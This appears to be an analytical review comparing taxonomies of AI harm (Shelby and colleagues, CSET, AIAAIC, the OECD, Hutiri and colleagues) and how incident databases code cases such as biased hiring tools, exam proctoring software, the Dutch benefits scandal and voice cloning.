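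One of Johnson's examples is a recruitment tool that Amazon developed in 2014. Amazon left out markers of gender but trained the tool on ten years of data from a male-dominated industry, and the tool scored men higher. Johnson discusses a proposal by Davis, Williams and Yang to deliberately raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants. Johnson thinks this does not go far enough and wants to change how the technology industry distributes power and opportunity.

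A second example is software that watches for cheating in remote exams. A task force at the University of Southern California confirmed that the software made more errors with dark-skinned students. Mike Ananny, a member of the task force, argued that the software was at fault both for treating students differently and for being built on the assumption that everyone had a quiet room. He also faulted teachers for not questioning its reports, and the university for having relied for years on large classes with as little labour as possible.

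This example is also the best defence of naming and measuring harms. Because the task force had a higher error rate to explain, it looked beyond the software to the university's finances. Shelby and colleagues would agree with much of Johnson's argument, since they too think that technical fixes are not enough. But none of their twenty sub-types prompts a team to ask whether it should build the product at all, so a company could use the list to patch one fault after another.

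Researchers can use the taxonomy to criticise the purpose of some systems, which greater accuracy wouldn't change. Wang and colleagues did this in their disability review when they added the medical model of disability as a cultural harm.

They also criticise their own approach because a review that looks only for harm risks portraying disabled people as passive recipients of technology, and leaves out the ways they resist it or use it for their own purposes. Their example is GoblinTools, a set of AI tools built by and for neurodivergent people. Wang and colleagues recommend involving disabled people in design, but warn that companies can use the language of participation to hide exploitation, and that "participation" sometimes means a single design session.

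## Do incident databases classify harm in the same way?

*Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) reports that the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor each classify harm in their own way. None of these databases, which are the best known, has adopted the Shelby taxonomy as its scheme, although Shelby and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database when they compiled their list.

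### Working from a news report

Shelby and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for product teams who want to foresee harm. Coders for incident databases work after something has gone wrong, usually with only news reports as evidence. They have to determine who was harmed, whether the harm really happened, and whether AI played much of a part in it. Two coders who read the same article should also choose the same label, because otherwise the totals will be unreliable.

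Much of the work under the AI Incident Database's current rules is deciding whether an event counts at all, regardless of the type of harm. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Near harm also counts, but only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it is near harm when a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

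The standard fields for a new record cover the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved, but not the type of harm. Editors can approximate this by entering an interest, such as privacy, as the harmed party. Counting incidents by type of harm requires adding a separate classification scheme.

The rules also exclude some harms in the Shelby taxonomy. Atherton and McGregor exclude "ordinary friction", so having to keep repeating commands to a voice assistant would probably not be recorded as an incident, although Shelby and colleagues would call it increased labour. Editors treat a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an "issue", a hazard that has not yet led to a known incident. A study showing that speech recognition makes more errors with Black speakers would count as an issue. Quality-of-service harms would therefore be scarce among the incidents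 whichever classification scheme the coders used.

### The CSET framework

The most detailed harm labels in the AI Incident Database come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out a general framework that other organisations can adapt. It defines an AI harm by four elements: an entity that experiences the harm, a harm event (harm that happened) or harm issue (harm that reasonably could have happened), an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour.

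Requiring a direct link between the AI system and the harm excludes some accidents that involve AI. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to deploy its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase don't count this as an AI harm. They do count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car's software was poor at recognising pedestrians outside marked crossings.

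They then divide harm into tangible and intangible. A third party can verify tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, but usually can't verify intangible harm, such as discrimination or psychological harm. They separate the two because their annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. They discuss an automated camera at a Scottish football match that kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others would say the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress.

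Most of the Shelby taxonomy deals with harms that CSET would call intangible. In CSET's version for the AI Incident Database, coders record only three kinds of intangible harm: harmful content, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. They record whether a tangible harm occurred or was a near miss, but not whether an intangible harm occurred, because the reports often lack the detail.

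CSET's definition of AI is also narrower than the Shelby taxonomy's "algorithmic system". Hoffmann and Frase discuss a formula that doctors had used for decades to estimate kidney function. It included a multiplier for race and underestimated the risk to African-American patients. CSET excludes the case because the formula isn't AI, but the case would fit the Shelby taxonomy, probably as a quality-of-service harm.

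According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two CSET annotators classified each incident independently, and the team then peer-reviewed the results and checked a random selection. The number of incidents counted as harm depends on the definition used. In the charts, race was a basis for differential treatment in 43 of the annotated incidents, but only 37 of those met CSET's definition of AI harm.

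CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counts 214 incidents with CSET's labels in the database, and describes the framework as an example of what annotators can do rather than a solution to the database's annotation problems.

Hoffmann and Frase don't cite Shelby and colleagues. They developed their framework by annotating about 100 incidents and talking to organisations including NIST and the OECD. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to rate the severity of incidents in the AI Incident Database, has thirteen harm categories. The original ten are based on Hoffmann and Frase's CSET framework, although MIT had already copied the Shelby taxonomy's harms into its AI Risk Repository.

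### The AIAAIC taxonomy

AIAAIC's volunteers wanted a taxonomy that journalists, campaigners and ordinary citizens could use to report harm. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) argue that existing taxonomies mostly serve practitioners and governments and neglect the public.

They define harm as "physical, psychological or other form of damage to third-parties" resulting from the use of an AI, algorithmic or automation system. Unlike the Shelby taxonomy's definition, this one doesn't depend on anyone's lived experience, so damage to a building or a company's finances can count. They divide harm into nine types, with 69 specific harms below them:

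| AIAAIC harm type | Example of a specific harm |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Impersonation or identity theft |
| Physical | Bodily injury |
| Psychological | Addiction |
| Reputational | Defamation |
| Financial and business | Loss of earnings |
| Human rights and civil liberties | Discrimination |
| Societal and cultural | Job losses |
| Political and economic | Damage to political institutions |
| Environmental | Damage from a system's use of energy or water |

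More than 25 volunteers worked on the taxonomy from June 2023. They surveyed about 50 users of the repository, reviewed earlier taxonomies and human rights charters, and asked outside experts for comments. Between February and April 2024 they tested their draft in nine rounds, producing over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. After each round they looked for cases where annotators disagreed and revised the definitions.

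Abercrombie and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. They expected the score to rise as the definitions improved, but they report no figures in their main text. All the annotators also belonged to the working group. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that people who had no part in writing the taxonomy might find it harder to use.

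Annotators mark each harm as actual if the sources explicitly state that it occurred, or as potential if the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely.

Abercrombie and colleagues list the Shelby taxonomy among those with a "specific scope", even though it is meant to cover every algorithmic system. They don't discuss its categories one by one. They also report that a taxonomy they call "SHAS" covers all nine of their harm types except reputational harm. "SHAS" matches the initials of Shelby and colleagues' title, *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, but they cite a different paper, by Rismani, Shelby and others, on safety engineering. If they meant the Shelby taxonomy, they overlooked an entry, because Hutiri and colleagues found reputational harm among its specific harms.

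Abercrombie and colleagues called their taxonomy a first version and planned to keep revising it, so AIAAIC's current categories may differ from these nine.

### The OECD's categories

Hutiri and colleagues describe the OECD's 2023 scheme as classifying harms by type, severity, scope and geographic scale. The scheme also distinguishes harms by whether they have materialised, whether they are reversible, and whether they recur. The Shelby taxonomy covers only type, so even if the OECD's staff consulted it, they would have had to find the other dimensions elsewhere.

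### One case under three schemes

A Dutch case shows how the choice of classification scheme changes what a coder records. In 2018 journalists discovered that the tax authority was using a risk prediction system to detect welfare fraud. The authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefits fraud and stopped their payments, which pushed many into debt. Because the system treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, the authority disproportionately accused immigrant families.

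Hoffmann and Frase classify the families' debts as financial loss and the treatment of immigrants as differential treatment. The other classifications in the table were made for this comparison from the published definitions, not by any of the three teams.

| Part of the case | Shelby taxonomy | AIAAIC taxonomy | CSET scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant families lose benefits and fall into debt | Allocative harm (economic loss) | Financial loss; loss of benefits | Tangible harm (financial loss) |
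| Other families lose benefits and fall into debt | No clear place, unless they belong to another disadvantaged group | Financial loss; loss of benefits | Tangible harm (financial loss) |
| The system treats a second nationality as a sign of fraud | Representational harm (stereotyping) | Discrimination | Intangible harm (differential treatment) |
| Did the harm occur? | No field for this | Actual | Yes for the financial loss; no field for the differential treatment |

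The schemes differ most over the families who were not immigrants. These families lost money in the same way, but Shelby and colleagues reserve allocative harm for disadvantaged groups, so a coder who followed their definition strictly might leave them out. The total for financial losses would then be lower than under the other two schemes.

The Shelby taxonomy's label describes the use of the second nationality better because it identifies the assumption behind the accusations, that foreigners are more likely to cheat. "Differential treatment" would also apply to a system that rejected immigrants because of a typo in its code.

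A category's name could also mislead a coder. "Service or benefit loss" seems to fit families who lost their benefits, but Shelby and colleagues use it for the loss people suffer when a system works worse for their group. That might cover the immigrant families, whom the system wrongly accused more often, but it wouldn't cover everyone whose payments stopped.

### Speech generators

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI came closest to using the Shelby taxonomy on real incidents. They studied software that generates speech, including software that clones a particular person's voice. They collected 35 incidents, dated 2019 to 2023, from the three public databases and an internal one.

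They first labelled the incidents with harms from several existing schemes, including Shelby's, CSET's, the OECD's and one by Weidinger's group. They couldn't combine the categories into a scheme that captured what mattered about these cases. They then borrowed the idea of a "pathway to harm", the chain of events that leads to damage, from environmental risk assessment. They used it to build a new taxonomy, relabelled the incidents, and repeated the process several times.

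The new taxonomy records whether each affected party was the subject of generated speech, interacted with the system, suffered because of it, or was excluded from it. It also records who was responsible, whether they created the system or only deployed it, and whether they meant to cause harm.

In one of their cases, from the United States, an anonymous account on the messaging service Telegram sold "swatting" attacks, which used synthetic voices to phone in false threats and send police to a chosen address. The victims never used the software. The calls deceived the police, who also did harm when they acted on them. A coder could use the Shelby taxonomy to record the injuries and distress, but not to record that the police were both deceived and a source of harm.

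In another group of cases, voice actors found that companies were selling synthetic copies of their voices. One had signed a contract in 2005 that turned out to permit unlimited AI use. Hutiri and colleagues match the actors' lost income to economic loss in the Shelby taxonomy, though voice actors as such are not a disadvantaged group.

They found many other counterparts in the Shelby taxonomy, including non-consensual data collection, disinformation, online abuse and emotional harm. But they found none for impersonation, which they recorded in 20 of the 35 incidents, or for copyright theft.

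Hutiri and colleagues explain this by saying that Shelby and colleagues wrote about predictive AI, and that the Shelby taxonomy lacks harms to people who are the subject of AI or interact with it. This claim is too strong, because the taxonomy also covers generative systems, and Hutiri and colleagues' own comparison matches loss of autonomy and behavioural manipulation to its entries. The taxonomy does have a gap for voice cloning, which was much less common when Shelby and colleagues compiled it.

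Hutiri and colleagues also used the Shelby taxonomy to extend their own taxonomy beyond speech. They added one type for participation harms, which include alienation, increased labour, and service or benefit loss, and another for misrepresentation. They took individual harms from the Shelby taxonomy but did not adopt its five categories.

### Are the categories too hard to apply to reported events?

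Hutiri and colleagues argue that general taxonomies such as Shelby's are hard to adapt to new kinds of case because the reasons for their categories aren't explicit. The researchers' own difficulty supports this argument, but it isn't strong evidence against the Shelby taxonomy in particular, because they were trying to reconcile several schemes at once.

Wang and colleagues sorted 175 harms with the Shelby taxonomy in their disability review. They had an advantage over incident coders because they worked from research papers, which often quoted disabled people about their experiences. A journalist may report that thousands of families lost their benefits without describing how any of them felt. If harm is defined as an adverse lived experience, the coder then has to guess what the families experienced. The definition is therefore a bigger obstacle than the number of categories. AIAAIC's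 volunteers managed with 69 specific harms, more than three times the number of sub-types in the Shelby taxonomy.

Overlap between categories is a weaker objection because AIAAIC's specific harms also overlap, and its annotators can give an incident any number of labels.

A scheme built from incidents misses some harms. Hutiri and colleagues had categories for stereotyping and erasure but found no incidents that fit them. They don't conclude that speech generators are free of these harms. The software might not work for people with speech impediments, for example, and journalists might not report it. MIT acknowledges a similar limit in its tracker, which rates incidents one at a time and so misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses from AI.
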